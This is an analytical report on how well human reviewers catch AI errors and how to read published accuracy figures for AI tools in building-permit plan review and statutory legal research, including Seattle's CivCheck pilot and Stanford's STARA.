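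Trained people also did better in direct comparisons. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI had suggested a wrong label, and online workers were wrong on 76%. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy did so 3.9% of the time. Building officials would probably do better than the online workers in these experiments, but the caseworkers and pathologists show that experience alone doesn't solve the problem.

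In law, the most visible evidence comes from court filings. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with made-up citations, and the number was growing each year despite sanctions. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama attorney who promised a court that the fake citations would stop and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". These filings show that some lawyers don't check citations even when checking takes a minute, but not how common this is, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer caught the error.

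Successful checks mostly go unrecorded for the same reason. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, describes one in which a social worker read an AI summary of an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different", which could have led to the wrong care plan.

Made-up cases are also an easy kind of legal error to catch. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained of answers that cite a real case for a principle the case does not contain. Only someone who reads the case will notice the error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the peer-reviewed literature on legal AI as small and finds that the studies in it measure quite different things, so there is no good figure for how often lawyers catch such errors.

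### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer distorts a reviewer's judgement, one remedy is to hide it until the reviewer has given their own answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The low switching rates among the cadets and the public are consistent with that finding, since everyone in both groups answered before seeing the AI's answer.

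However, another experiment suggests that people may abandon their own judgment even when they answer before hearing from a machine. Scientific American describes a simulation in which people classified images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then commented at random on each choice. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they reversed them in most cases where the robot disagreed.

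Requiring a written reason for each change might help, as might sending disagreements to a colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. Either way, the agency would have the reviewer's original answer on file, which is useful even if the reviewer later abandons it.

Answering first should also help reviewers catch omissions, for example if a plan reviewer lists the applicable requirements before opening the report. This benefit is inferred more than tested, because *What is Human in Judgment?* measured only whether people accepted wrong advice.

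This method requires the reviewer to do the whole job, so it makes more sense for checks where a missed error could be dangerous, such as fire escapes, than for fence heights.

### Explanations that are quick to check

In *AI Knows Best?*, adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain this result, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer needs only seconds to check a line labeled "42 inches" across the stair on sheet A-103, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning gives them more to read and nothing to measure.

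There is some evidence that pointing to the source saves time. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, had 206 law students work on legal complaints. The students finished 30% faster when AI had highlighted parts of the text, with no measured loss of quality, while an AI summary made no difference. In an earlier test the paper describes, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their time from 148 seconds to 83, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary didn't help.

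The test included only two employees, and their speed does not show how well they caught errors. They also said that the useful kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more, which would be bad if the summaries were wrong. Gosciak and colleagues are still studying whether exact quotations from policy manuals make caseworkers more accurate.

A highlight also shows only what the software detected. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a tool meant to address this by pointing reviewers to facts a summary may have left out, as well as to unsupported claims. The equivalent for plan review would be a list of requirements the software did not check, though it would still omit any the software had failed to identify.

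Some tools withhold low-confidence predictions from users. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding these predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong predictions but increased the number of missed cases. A plan-review tool should therefore mark an uncertain item "not checked", because a reviewer could easily mistake a blank for a pass.

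### Making agreement take as much work as disagreement

Most review software lets people accept a result with one click but requires an explanation if they reject it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of their participants to supply the right number whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The first group corrected fewer figures and let more errors through.

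The effect was small, and the same people also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who the participants were. An agency that cares equally about both kinds of mistake could ignore the effect, but a permit office worried mainly about missed violations should take it into account.

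Requiring the same written record for an accepted result as for a rejected one would make the two decisions take similar effort. Beck and colleagues did not test this requirement, so the case for it is inferred from their result. It could easily fail if reviewers paste in the AI's own explanation, so it is better to ask them for a fresh measurement than for a written explanation.

Paying people to be careful has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth of that group, but it made no meaningful difference. According to Scientific American, researchers at the Wharton School found that cash for correct answers and feedback on each item both reduced deference to a faulty AI, but neither eliminated it.

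Warning people about AI errors also has a limited effect on whether they check its work. Students at Boston University who heard that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly were more likely to check its summaries. A similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect, partly because some of the students already trusted it with mathematics. People may learn more from experience than from warnings. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. However, these are self-reports, and careful students may have found more fabrications because they were already checking more.

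The reviewer's attitude also seems to matter. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A supervisor could consider this when choosing who checks the software, but it would be unwise to rely on the people most hostile to it.

### Workload limits and rotation

Most of the evidence for limiting how many results a person checks comes from studies of time pressure. In the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a time limit. With the limit, the experts abandoned correct answers no more often than without it, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. Some of the Boston students also said the time limit led them to check less.

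More time doesn't guarantee a better search. Becker and colleagues list forced delays among the remedies that have failed to stop people missing rare targets. In Beck's experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower workers did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. A reviewer with 20 minutes has time to go back to the drawing, but somebody has to make sure the reviewer does so.

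The results on long sessions are also unclear. The caseworkers in Gosciak's study answered faster as the test went on, which could mean tiredness or practice. Those with a chatbot became slightly more accurate towards the end, while those without one became slightly less accurate. These results don't support a particular limit, such as 50 results a day. An office could find its own limit by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

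Rotation has even less support, because none of these experiments moved people between checking AI results and other work. The nearest evidence is on adding a second reader, which Becker and colleagues report reduced misses of rare targets in some studies but had no benefit in others. Rotation may still be worth having because a plan reviewer who regularly reviews some buildings without the software keeps the skill needed to notice what the software leaves out.

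### The fair comparison is between whole procedures

The strongest reply to Green is that people who work without AI also make mistakes. The unaided caseworkers got only 49% of their answers right. In New York, the comptroller's team found problems that the buildings department's own auditors had missed. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring and confirmation bias, and studies of randomly assigned asylum cases in which the result varied enormously with the judge. Green would require an agency to show that people can oversee its software, but no agency had to show that its staff could do the job unaided.

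A poor human check is not in itself a reason to reject the software. It is more useful to compare whole procedures, such as staff alone, software alone, and staff who see the software's answers. Gosciak and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Staff alone scored 49%, and staff with a chatbot that was right 80% to 93% of the time scored 73%. The real chatbot on which the researchers had modelled the experiment got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right by itself. By this comparison, human review made the final answers worse than the software's own.

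*Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people who consulted a language model scored lower (71%) than the model did alone (75%), though they improved on their unaided score of 55%. This doesn't mean that an agency should remove the people. The real chatbot's score fell to 76% when it had to answer a sample of the questions in its own words. The caseworkers could not look anything up, and an official who consults the manual might well outscore both them and the chatbot.

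Even reviewers who work independently may be unable to correct many of the AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that unaided people got only 19% of 76 difficult items right when an AI had got them all wrong. Hiding the AI's answer keeps it from influencing a reviewer, but it doesn't help a reviewer who would have made the same mistake. For those cases an agency needs a better source, such as the full statute, the latest drawings or someone who knows the subject.

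Averages also don't show which types of error remain. Suppose staff miss ten violations in a batch of plans when working alone and six when using the software. If the ten were mostly missing labels and all six involve exits, the city has made its buildings more dangerous despite missing fewer violations. A trial has to record the type of each error for every procedure. Like the one in Colorado, it also has to include staff working without the software under the same conditions.

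## How much of what a plan reviewer finds does the software find?

Few cities have published enough for an outsider to work out what their plan-review software misses. Seattle has come closest with its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, published in June 2026, which gives the results of a trial that ran from March to October 2025. CivCheck uses AI to extract structured data from forms and drawings, then applies fixed rules to that data. Seattle wanted to know whether applicants could use it to correct their own mistakes before they applied. City staff would still do their full review afterwards.

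The trial had two parts. One tested whether CivCheck could detect incomplete applications, which Seattle's staff look for at "intake screening". The other tested whether it could detect designs that broke the zoning or building code, which staff look for later, at plan review. The headline results were 87% for intake and 92% for plan review.

The 92% measures accuracy, but the 87% is recall, the share of the staff's findings that CivCheck also found, so comparing them doesn't show that the software was better at plan review than at intake. *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, a shorter summary from the City of Seattle, reports both as the percentage of checks that were "accurate", and the Florida League of Cities repeats them that way to its members.

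### Intake: 87% of some problems, 53% of all of them

For the intake test, the city chose 29 residential applications that its staff had recently screened. CivCheck's employees set up 34 checks and ran the original files through them. Nineteen looked for a particular document, such as a geotechnical report or a rat abatement form. Most of the others checked whether the documents were legible, signed and complete, including details such as the north arrow on the site plan.

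City staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting these applications.

| Staff's reasons for rejection | Number | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck also found the problem | 48 | 53% |
| CivCheck had a check for the problem but missed it | 7 | 8% |
| CivCheck had no check for the problem | 35 | 39% |

The 87% is 48 of the 55 problems that CivCheck had a check for, but applicants care about all 90 problems. If the 29 applicants had used CivCheck and fixed everything it found, staff would still have had 42 reasons to reject their applications.

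Most of that gap comes from coverage. If CivCheck had caught the seven problems it missed, it would still have found only 61% of the total. Seattle could add more checks, but it can't assume that the new ones would also catch 87%. The project team chose the 34 because it thought software could handle them, and the rest may well be harder.

The sample is also small. With 55 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94% for the 87% figure, and from 43% to 63% for the 53% figure. These ranges should be somewhat wider, because the problems came from only 29 applications and one confusing set of plans can cause several misses.

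CivCheck also reported that four applications needed a topographic survey, which staff had not asked for. The city's rules would normally have required one in all four cases, but the staff member had used their discretion to waive it. One project was on a site with steep slopes, which usually require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the geotechnical team and agreed that the slopes didn't matter.

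CivCheck had applied the written rule correctly all four times, but its answer was still wrong for the applicant, who might have paid for a survey the city didn't want. If these were its only false flags, its precision was 48 out of 52, or 92%. Seattle suggests tuning the checks further, or letting people apply once they have passed most of them. Some applicants it interviewed asked for a way to skip a check by explaining why it didn't apply.

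Seattle describes no case in which CivCheck found a real problem that the intake staff had missed, so the test gives no evidence that the software would make the city's own screening more thorough. The software would instead be useful for telling applicants about problems earlier.

### Plan review: about 81 missed violations, out of an unknown total

The second test used 57 applications that were then going through plan review. Reviewers did their ordinary zoning and structural reviews before looking at CivCheck's results.

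CivCheck's employees had set up 67 checks for this test. Twenty covered zoning, such as building height and yard size, 18 covered rooms and fittings, 14 covered fire and smoke, and 13 covered exits, stairs, ramps and guards. Only two were labeled "structural".

Seattle counted 1,262 checks across the 57 applications:

- In 91.7%, CivCheck and the reviewer agreed on whether the plans passed.
- In 6.4%, CivCheck passed something that the reviewer wanted corrected. These are missed violations.
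- In 1.9%, CivCheck failed something that the reviewer approved. These are false flags.

Seattle calls the 6.4% its "false positive rate", though many people would use that term for the 1.9%. The League advises cities to ask vendors how they handle false positives, and a city that does so would first need to ask which of the two errors the vendor means.

If these percentages refer to all 1,262 checks, CivCheck missed about 81 violations and raised about 24 false flags. To judge the 81, one has to know how many violations there were altogether, and Seattle doesn't give that number. If *p* is the share of checks where the plans really needed correction, CivCheck's recall is 1 − 0.064/*p*, which depends heavily on *p*:

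| Share of checks that needed correction | Violations | Found by CivCheck | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 45 | 36% |
| 15% | 189 | 108 | 57% |
| 25% | 316 | 235 | 74% |
| 40% | 505 | 424 | 84% |

All four rows are consistent with 91.7% agreement. In the top row, the software is nearly useless as a safeguard, and a program that passed every plan without checking it would have agreed with the reviewers 90% of the time. In the bottom row, the software finds five out of six violations.

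An appendix on common errors gives some evidence of which row is closest. It lists nine corrections for covering too much of the lot, at a rate of 75%, which implies 12 zoning reviews. It also lists eight corrections for smoke alarms, at 44%, which implies 18 structural reviews. The listed corrections total 53 for zoning and 66 for structural, so a project with one review of each kind would have had about eight corrections on average.

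The recall estimate depends on how many checks the software ran on each project. The average was about 22, based on 1,262 checks on 57 applications. If the sampled projects matched that average, the eight corrections per project were 37% of checks, and recall was about 82%. If they went through all 67 checks, the share was 12% and recall was about 47%. Even this wide range assumes that the sampled reviews were typical and that the appendix counts the same kind of correction.

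Running all 67 checks on all 57 applications would make 3,819 checks. Seattle counted a third of that and doesn't explain the difference. Some checks don't apply to every house, such as the four fire protection checks about garages. If CivCheck skipped any checks that did apply, those are omissions too, and the 6.4% doesn't include them.

Seattle also doesn't break down the 81 missed violations by type. Its list of checks ranges from the width of a garage entrance to the size of the bedroom window people would use to escape a fire. A city considering relying on the software would want to know which kinds of violation the software missed.

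### When silence counts as agreement

Seattle also measured agreement by counting how often reviewers sent feedback, which they could do if they thought that CivCheck had made a mistake or that a result needed clarifying. They did so for 86 of the 1,262 checks, or 6.8%. Seattle describes the lack of feedback on the other 1,176 as "implying agreement".

The reviewers' final decisions differed from CivCheck's in 8.3% of checks, or about 105, but they sent only 86 feedback comments. So they disagreed with the software at least 19 times without sending feedback, and more often if some of the comments only asked for clarification. The feedback measure would therefore have counted at least nearly a fifth of the known disagreements as agreement.

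This calculation assumes that all the percentages use the same base of 1,262 checks. Seattle states that base for the feedback but not for the final decisions. The three figures for final decisions add to 100%, so they at least share a base with each other.

A reviewer might also have said nothing because they hadn't looked. Seattle gave roughly 40 employees access to CivCheck, and at least 14 actively helped check its results. The comparison with final decisions is better evidence because it relies on what reviewers decided. But even there, a reviewer who had never thought about the heat detector in a garage could have seen CivCheck's "pass" and clicked "approve".

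Neither measure includes violations that both CivCheck and the reviewer missed, since these look the same as agreement. Such cases are probably not rare, judging by how much New York's own auditors missed. Seattle reports no planted errors and no independent second review, either of which could have helped estimate how many there were. The 81 is therefore better read as a minimum.

### Small houses, the vendor's staff and a moving target

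All of these results are for what Seattle calls "middle housing", which includes townhouses, single-family homes and backyard cottages. These buildings come under the Seattle Residential Code, which is simpler than the code for larger buildings. The trial would not have covered the hotel stair with its three possible widths. But most of the new residential permits Seattle has issued in recent years are for small housing, so software that worked only on houses would still be useful.

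Even for houses, the 67 checks cover a small part of the review. Seattle's summary mentions "thousands of requirements" in its building codes. On average, six teams review each set of plans, and the trial left out several of their subjects, including trees, energy and drainage. Some reviewers asked for more checks on fire-resistant roofs and ventilation. Several complained about the interface, for example that CivCheck failed to recognise text in images. This is a serious fault because the tool applies fixed rules to what the AI has read.

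Employees of the vendor, CivCheck, set up the checks, loaded the applications and helped compare the software's intake results with the staff's. Nothing suggests that they did any of this unfairly, but they know their product far better than a homeowner would. No applicant used the working software. The 20 builders, homeowners and others whom the city interviewed saw a demonstration with the AI switched off and the code checks left out. Some of them noticed that they would be asked to confirm that CivCheck had found the right things on their drawings, which applicants don't do now.

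CivCheck also adjusted its checks during the trial to match how Seattle's reviewers interpret the rules, and its results improved. These changes make the 91.7% hard to interpret. It may be too low for the final version because it includes results from earlier ones, or too high for new applications if the company tuned the checks on some of the plans it was scored on. Seattle could find out by running the final version, unchanged, on another 57 applications that the company has never seen.

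### The time it might save

Seattle took projects that had already gone through the process and modelled what would have happened if applicants had fixed some of their errors beforehand. It didn't measure whether CivCheck saves time.

| | Actual | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average intake cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
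| Median plan-review cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The day counts include the time applicants spend on corrections. For intake, scenario A uses the 34 checks from the trial and assumes that applicants fix everything CivCheck finds. Scenario B assumes that the software can do all of the staff's intake checks and that applicants submit perfect applications. The "46-day reduction" that Seattle highlights comes from scenario B, so it depends on the tool finding 100% of the problems, although it found 53% in the trial.

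The plan-review scenarios are based even less on the test results. Scenario A assumes that CivCheck makes one zoning review and one structural review unnecessary, and Scenario B assumes that it removes an entire cycle.

The share of problems the software finds matters because one remaining problem is enough to cause another review cycle, which takes about a month. An applicant can therefore fix most of the problems and still save no time. Suppose an application has three problems and the software has a 53% chance of finding each one independently. It will find all three only 15% of the time, compared with 66% if the chance is 87%. Real problems tend to come in clusters, so the true numbers would differ.

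Plan review teams also work in parallel, so if the drainage team takes longest, a faster structural review doesn't get the permit issued any sooner. This is why scenario A saves only 15 days in plan review.

Seattle decided to recommend a larger pilot with real applicants, limited to completeness checks and open to anyone who wants to take part. Completeness requirements are fewer than code requirements and easier to turn into clear rules. Errors are also less dangerous. If the software overlooks a missing form, staff will probably ask for it a few weeks later, and no house will be less safe as a result. Seattle also worried about how applicants would interpret a "pass" on the building code.

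### "99% alignment" and other published figures

Other cities and vendors have published higher numbers than Seattle's, with much less explanation. Robert Peek, an official in Denver's permitting office, told a council committee that CivCheck had achieved "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" elsewhere. Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* names Honolulu, Vancouver, New York City and Seattle as cities that already use such tools. Peek's figure can't be right for Seattle by either of the city's own measures, which came out a few months later at 87% and 91.7%.

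The meaning of "alignment with reviewer expectations" is also unclear. It could be the share of flags that reviewers thought were reasonable, which would measure precision but not missed violations. It could also be a count like Seattle's, which treats silence as agreement. The Denver council approved the contract ten to one. The dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, had doubts about the software's reliability, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract*. Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that local architects and developers had told Alvidrez that AI might not handle complex zoning and the peculiarities of individual sites.

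The lowest published figure is an accuracy of about 80%, from Titusville, a Florida city that uses a rival product called SwiftGov. Chen (2026), in *Your City's AI Checked 250 Building Code Rules*, takes it from an announcement that the city was extending its contract after a 132-project pilot. The system evaluates roughly 250 rules in each engineering review, and Chen concludes that one check in five was wrong, or about 50 per project.

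If that reading is correct, a program that marked every rule as passed would have scored above 80% on any project with fewer than 50 violations, and the city would have had little reason to extend the contract. The 80% might instead be the share of the staff's corrections that SwiftGov found. That would be a good result, well above the 53% that CivCheck achieved at intake in Seattle. Without a definition of the 80%, nobody can tell whether Titusville's software did better or worse than Seattle's.

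SwiftGov's maker reports that its reviews of single-family homes are at least 90% accurate, according to the League. This may be consistent with Titusville's 80%, since houses are simpler than the commercial developments Titusville also handles. The two figures may also measure different things.

Honolulu's figures are more useful because the city says how it got them. The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck* compares 19 residential permits that went through CivCheck with 17 projects that did not.

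| | With CivCheck | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average corrections | 7.7 | 23.5 |
| Average plan-review cycles | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Average days in review | 32.5 | 73 |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, CivCheck eliminated about two-thirds of the corrections that reviewers would have asked for. But using CivCheck was optional, and the applicants who volunteered may have been better organised. The groups are also small, and they mix new houses with additions and alterations.

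The average of 7.7 corrections per application matters as much as the 67% reduction. Honolulu's reviewers found these problems after applicants had already used CivCheck, so a reviewer who treated its screening as sufficient would have missed them all. The figures also don't measure what the reviewers themselves missed. If reviewers looked less carefully at applications that the software had already screened, that would also lower the number of corrections.

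It will be hard to improve on this comparison. Honolulu planned to make CivCheck compulsory for residential permits from September 2026, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *How the AI tech required for residential permits works* (2026), so new residential applications will no longer include a group without it. Before then, the city had begun to put CivCheck users in a priority queue, so any time they saved during that period may be due to the queue rather than the software.

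CivCheck's owner, Clariti, makes larger claims about the same city. Clariti's *Honolulu, HI, Cuts Review Times by 70%* reports a 70% cut in plan-review time and an average cut of 64% in total review time, with 145 applications screened. Its guide for buyers, *AI plan review software*, reports permits arriving 80% faster with 70% fewer review cycles. The city's own averages work out to 55% fewer days and 59% fewer cycles. Clariti may have used later data or counted different stages of the process. All of these figures measure speed, not how many violations the software finds.

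The remaining claims are weaker still. Archistar, another vendor, advertises review cycles that are "up to" 55% shorter, which describes its best result. A spokesman for Louisville's mayor told Sequeira that, based on early tests, the city's system could cut "avoidable" resubmissions by half or more, but that figure depends on who decides which resubmissions were avoidable.

A city that wants a usable figure should ask a vendor for four counts from a recent trial: the total number of corrections staff required, how many of those the software found, how many it had a check for, and how many extra problems it reported. Seattle's intake test includes all four, so an outsider can recalculate its 87% as 53%. The same counts for plan review would have shown whether CivCheck found a third or four-fifths of the violations.

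### Reading drawings

Laboratory tests could fill this gap, since researchers can choose plans whose violations they already know. So far, though, these tests have mostly covered separate parts of the job.

Reading the drawings is the most important part of plan review. *AECV-Bench* (January 2026), a set of test questions about architectural and engineering drawings, noted that earlier work had not systematically tested general-purpose AI models on the drawings builders use. Further benchmarks followed, including *MMArch* (August 2026) and *ARCH-B* (September 2026). Such benchmarks can help a city choose between models, but they do not replace a trial on the city's own plans, because a model can answer most questions about a floor plan correctly and still miss a pipe that makes a stair too narrow.

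Some published tests are only demonstrations. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) tested the model FloorPlanVisionAIAdaptor on two floor plans, one of a single apartment with labelled rooms and one of several apartments with few labels. Two plans are so little evidence that a model might read both perfectly and still fail on three-quarters of all plans.

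Software does much better when it doesn't have to read a drawing. Architects increasingly design buildings as digital models, which store the width of a door as a number. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, cite an earlier system by Zhang and El-Gohary that worked from such models. It found 98.7% of the violations of one chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, with a precision of 87.6%. That is far better than anything in Seattle's results, but it covers only that chapter. A city that asked applicants for digital models could probably rely on its software more than one that accepts scanned sheets, though many applicants would be homeowners who don't have a digital model.

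In *Automatic Building Code Review*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested a design that resembles CivCheck's. A language model reads the question or the building file and passes the numbers to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking buildings against energy standards. Of the models they compared, GPT-4o had the best balance of speed and stability, while smaller models were inconsistent or failed. In one example, COMcheck returned a lighting power allowance of 3,019 watts for a 500-square-metre bank.

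GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models should be more reliable at this. But one problem that Wan and colleagues mention has little to do with model quality. The energy standard exists in an American and a metric edition, and the numbers in the two are not exact conversions. A limit of 25,000 square feet, which is about 2,323 square metres, appears as 2,300 square metres in the metric edition. A building of 2,310 square metres is above the metric limit but below the American one. The AI converts the units, so it could put the building on the wrong side of the limit even if its arithmetic is correct.

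Shi and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, studied an earlier step, turning the text of a code into rules that a computer can run. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 664 pairs of Singapore regulations and matching program outlines, and tested it on 68 more. It produced more accurate outlines than leading general-purpose models that were given only a few examples. The training and test sets came from the same codes, and some test cases shared their text or their answer with a training case, so the model might do worse on a code it wasn't trained on. Programmers still have to fill in the outlines. The study measures how much typing a city's rule-writers might save, but it doesn't test how many violations the finished rules would catch.

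### Structural engineering

The evidence for AI is thinnest in structural review. The two "structural" checks in Seattle's trial covered design criteria and foundation drainage, and neither seems to test whether a beam is strong enough. Seattle's structural reviewers were more doubtful than their colleagues that AI could assess complex engineering.

Software can do the calculations accurately, so they are not the obstacle. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents design a structure and a conventional program does the calculations. The researchers tested that program on ten standard problems. For simple beams, its results for bending, stress and sagging were within 1% of the textbook answers. For trusses, frames and a continuous beam, its results were within 2% to 3%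 of those from ANSYS, a widely used commercial program.

Those tests give the program the right span and load. In plan review, the AI would have to get both from the drawings, and small misreadings have large effects. For a simple beam under an even load, the bending force grows with the square of the span, and the sag grows with its fourth power. If the AI reads a span of 4.5 metres as 4.0, even an accurate program will calculate a bending force 21% too low and a sag 38% too low.

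A reviewer can catch that error by checking the span on the drawing. It is harder to notice a load that the AI left out, such as a rooftop water tank that appears only on the plumbing sheets. The calculation would be correct for the loads it included, so the reviewer would have to know about the tank from somewhere else.

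## Are the human answers a sound standard for judging statute checks?

The usual way to test software that searches statutes is to compare its answers with a list that lawyers compiled by hand. The list serves as the answer key, so if the lawyers overlooked a law, the software loses a point for finding it.

Lawyers do overlook laws, mostly because legal codes are so long. The US Code contains about 33 million words. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Justice Department set out in 1982 to count the crimes in it. After two years, its lawyers had only a rough estimate of 3,000. The researchers also had two San Francisco city employees look for the boards and commissions that the city's administrative code establishes. In about two hours, one found 21 of the 35 that the city already knew about and the other found 30, so either list would have been a poor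 standard for judging an AI's answers.

### How STARA searches a legal code

Surani and colleagues work at Stanford's RegLab, where they built the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, to compile statutory surveys. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the code into its smallest numbered units, then regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' trials, passages under 100 words gave the language model too little context, and passages over 2,000 words were too complex for it.
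2. It attaches what a reader would need to understand each passage: the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, and any earlier or later text that completes its sentences.
3. It applies a keyword filter, which leaves several thousand candidates. The user can switch the filter off, at a higher cost.
4. A language model turns the user's question into detailed criteria and applies them to each candidate in turn.
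5. It lists the passages the model accepted and those it rejected, with citations and the model's reasons.

The second step matters because a paragraph of the US Code may not make sense on its own. One consists only of a phrase about "any efficiencies or cost savings" from moving agencies into "the Corporation", which by itself requires nothing of anyone. The opening words of the sentence, which appear further up, make it part of a plan that the President must send to Congress. A definition elsewhere identifies the Corporation as the US International Development Finance Corporation. When Surani and colleagues had the model look for federal crimes in the bare text, its precision was 58%. With better instructions and the added context, it was 98%. Recall was at least 98% in every version, probably because it is easy to spot passages that look like crimes and harder to tell actual crimes from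 civil penalties.

The full system found 99.8% of the 1,469 criminal provisions on an earlier list, plus 514 that the list lacked. In their best runs, Google's research tool found 14% of the known provisions and OpenAI's found 4%. Westlaw's survey tool found 7%, and Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that it also returned 121 provisions that don't exist, more than half of its results. These tests date from 2025, and newer general-purpose tools may well do better.

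STARA's own figures also need careful reading. The earlier list came from a search for stock phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and almost any later search would find a crime written in those words. Recall could be lower for crimes in unusual wording, which the earlier list was also likely to miss. The 98% precision comes from a random sample of 50 results. Errors are more likely among the new finds, since people had already identified the others. If 2% of all 1,983 results are wrong and all the errors are among the 514 new finds, then about 8% of those finds aren't crimes.

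### How the Labor Department's tables became an answer key

A survey across fifty states is harder because each state writes its own code. American states run their own unemployment insurance within a federal framework, and the US Department of Labor publishes tables comparing their laws. About half a dozen of its lawyers spend roughly six months updating the 200 pages. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned the 2023 edition into a test called LaborBench. The tables seem about as good an answer key as anyone could hope for, because specialists compile them for real use and revise them regularly.

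But many of the tables list only the states that have a particular rule, such as a definition of "employer" that differs from federal law. Hariri and Ho got a yes-or-no answer for every state by counting listed states as yes and unlisted states as no. A "no" in the answer key can therefore be wrong because the table left out a state by mistake. Seattle's plan-review trial had a similar weakness because it treated a reviewer's silence as agreement.

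The tables also give no citations. Anyone who doubts an answer has to find the law again from scratch.

In the first tests, which used language models from 2024, the best combination of search method and model answered 72% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Hariri and Ho also checked 30 answers by hand. The search had retrieved the right section for 93% of them, but the model cited it in only 73%. When the citation was right, the answer matched the key only 79% of the time. The sample is tiny, but some of the mismatches could have been errors in the key.

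### Scores on 1,647 questions

Afane and colleagues then ran STARA, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions. Precision and recall here refer to the "yes" answers.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best earlier system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
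| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI's precision was no better than that of a program that always answers yes. It reported that 41 states define "employer" differently from federal law, when they copy the federal thresholds. Its answers also took a long time to check. For Alaska, it cited four provisions to show that the state could deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but none of them authorises the deduction.

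The three tools didn't get the same instructions. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, while the other two got more than 1,500 characters of definitions with the question about farm workers. STARA also had keyword filters that the researchers had written for these questions. Still, buyers of Westlaw AI face the same limit, so the result is a fair guide to the product, if not to the model behind it.

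Lexis+ AI gave different answers depending on how many states it searched at once. The researchers asked it 24 questions in a fifty-state survey and again in groups of three states. With the smaller groups, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer using the tool would do better to search a few states at a time and to look up any answer that changes between runs.

### The 135 laws that the department's lawyers missed

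The researchers first noticed errors in the key when they looked at self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA listed five states that were missing from the department's table, and the state codes supported all five. So the researchers checked the statutes for all 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the key's was no.

In 135 of them, STARA was right and the department had missed the law. In 44, STARA had misread the law or applied a rule that no longer had effect, and in the other two it had cited the wrong state's law. Crediting the 135 raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. (The published counts don't quite fit the percentages. STARA also had 69 misses, and 250 errors in 1,647 questions would mean an accuracy of 85% before the correction and 93% after it. The gain is about eight points either way.)

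All 135 omissions were among the department's "no" answers. The score for answering yes every time suggests that about half of the key's answers were no, so roughly one "no" in six was wrong. An agency that uses an old survey as an answer key should therefore trust its "no" answers much less than its "yes" answers.

The gaps also varied by state and topic. STARA found nine missing laws across 31 questions about Michigan, but none for Arizona or Kentucky. The department had missed 16 states' rules on retirement payments and 12 states' rules on dismissals involving alcohol or drugs. The largest group concerned waivers, which let people keep benefits the state paid them by mistake.

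In California, the department's table listed financial hardship as the only ground for a waiver. The statute also forgives the debt if the person was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience", and it allows a waiver if an employer induced or coerced the person. An official who relied on the table could demand money that the law lets the person keep.
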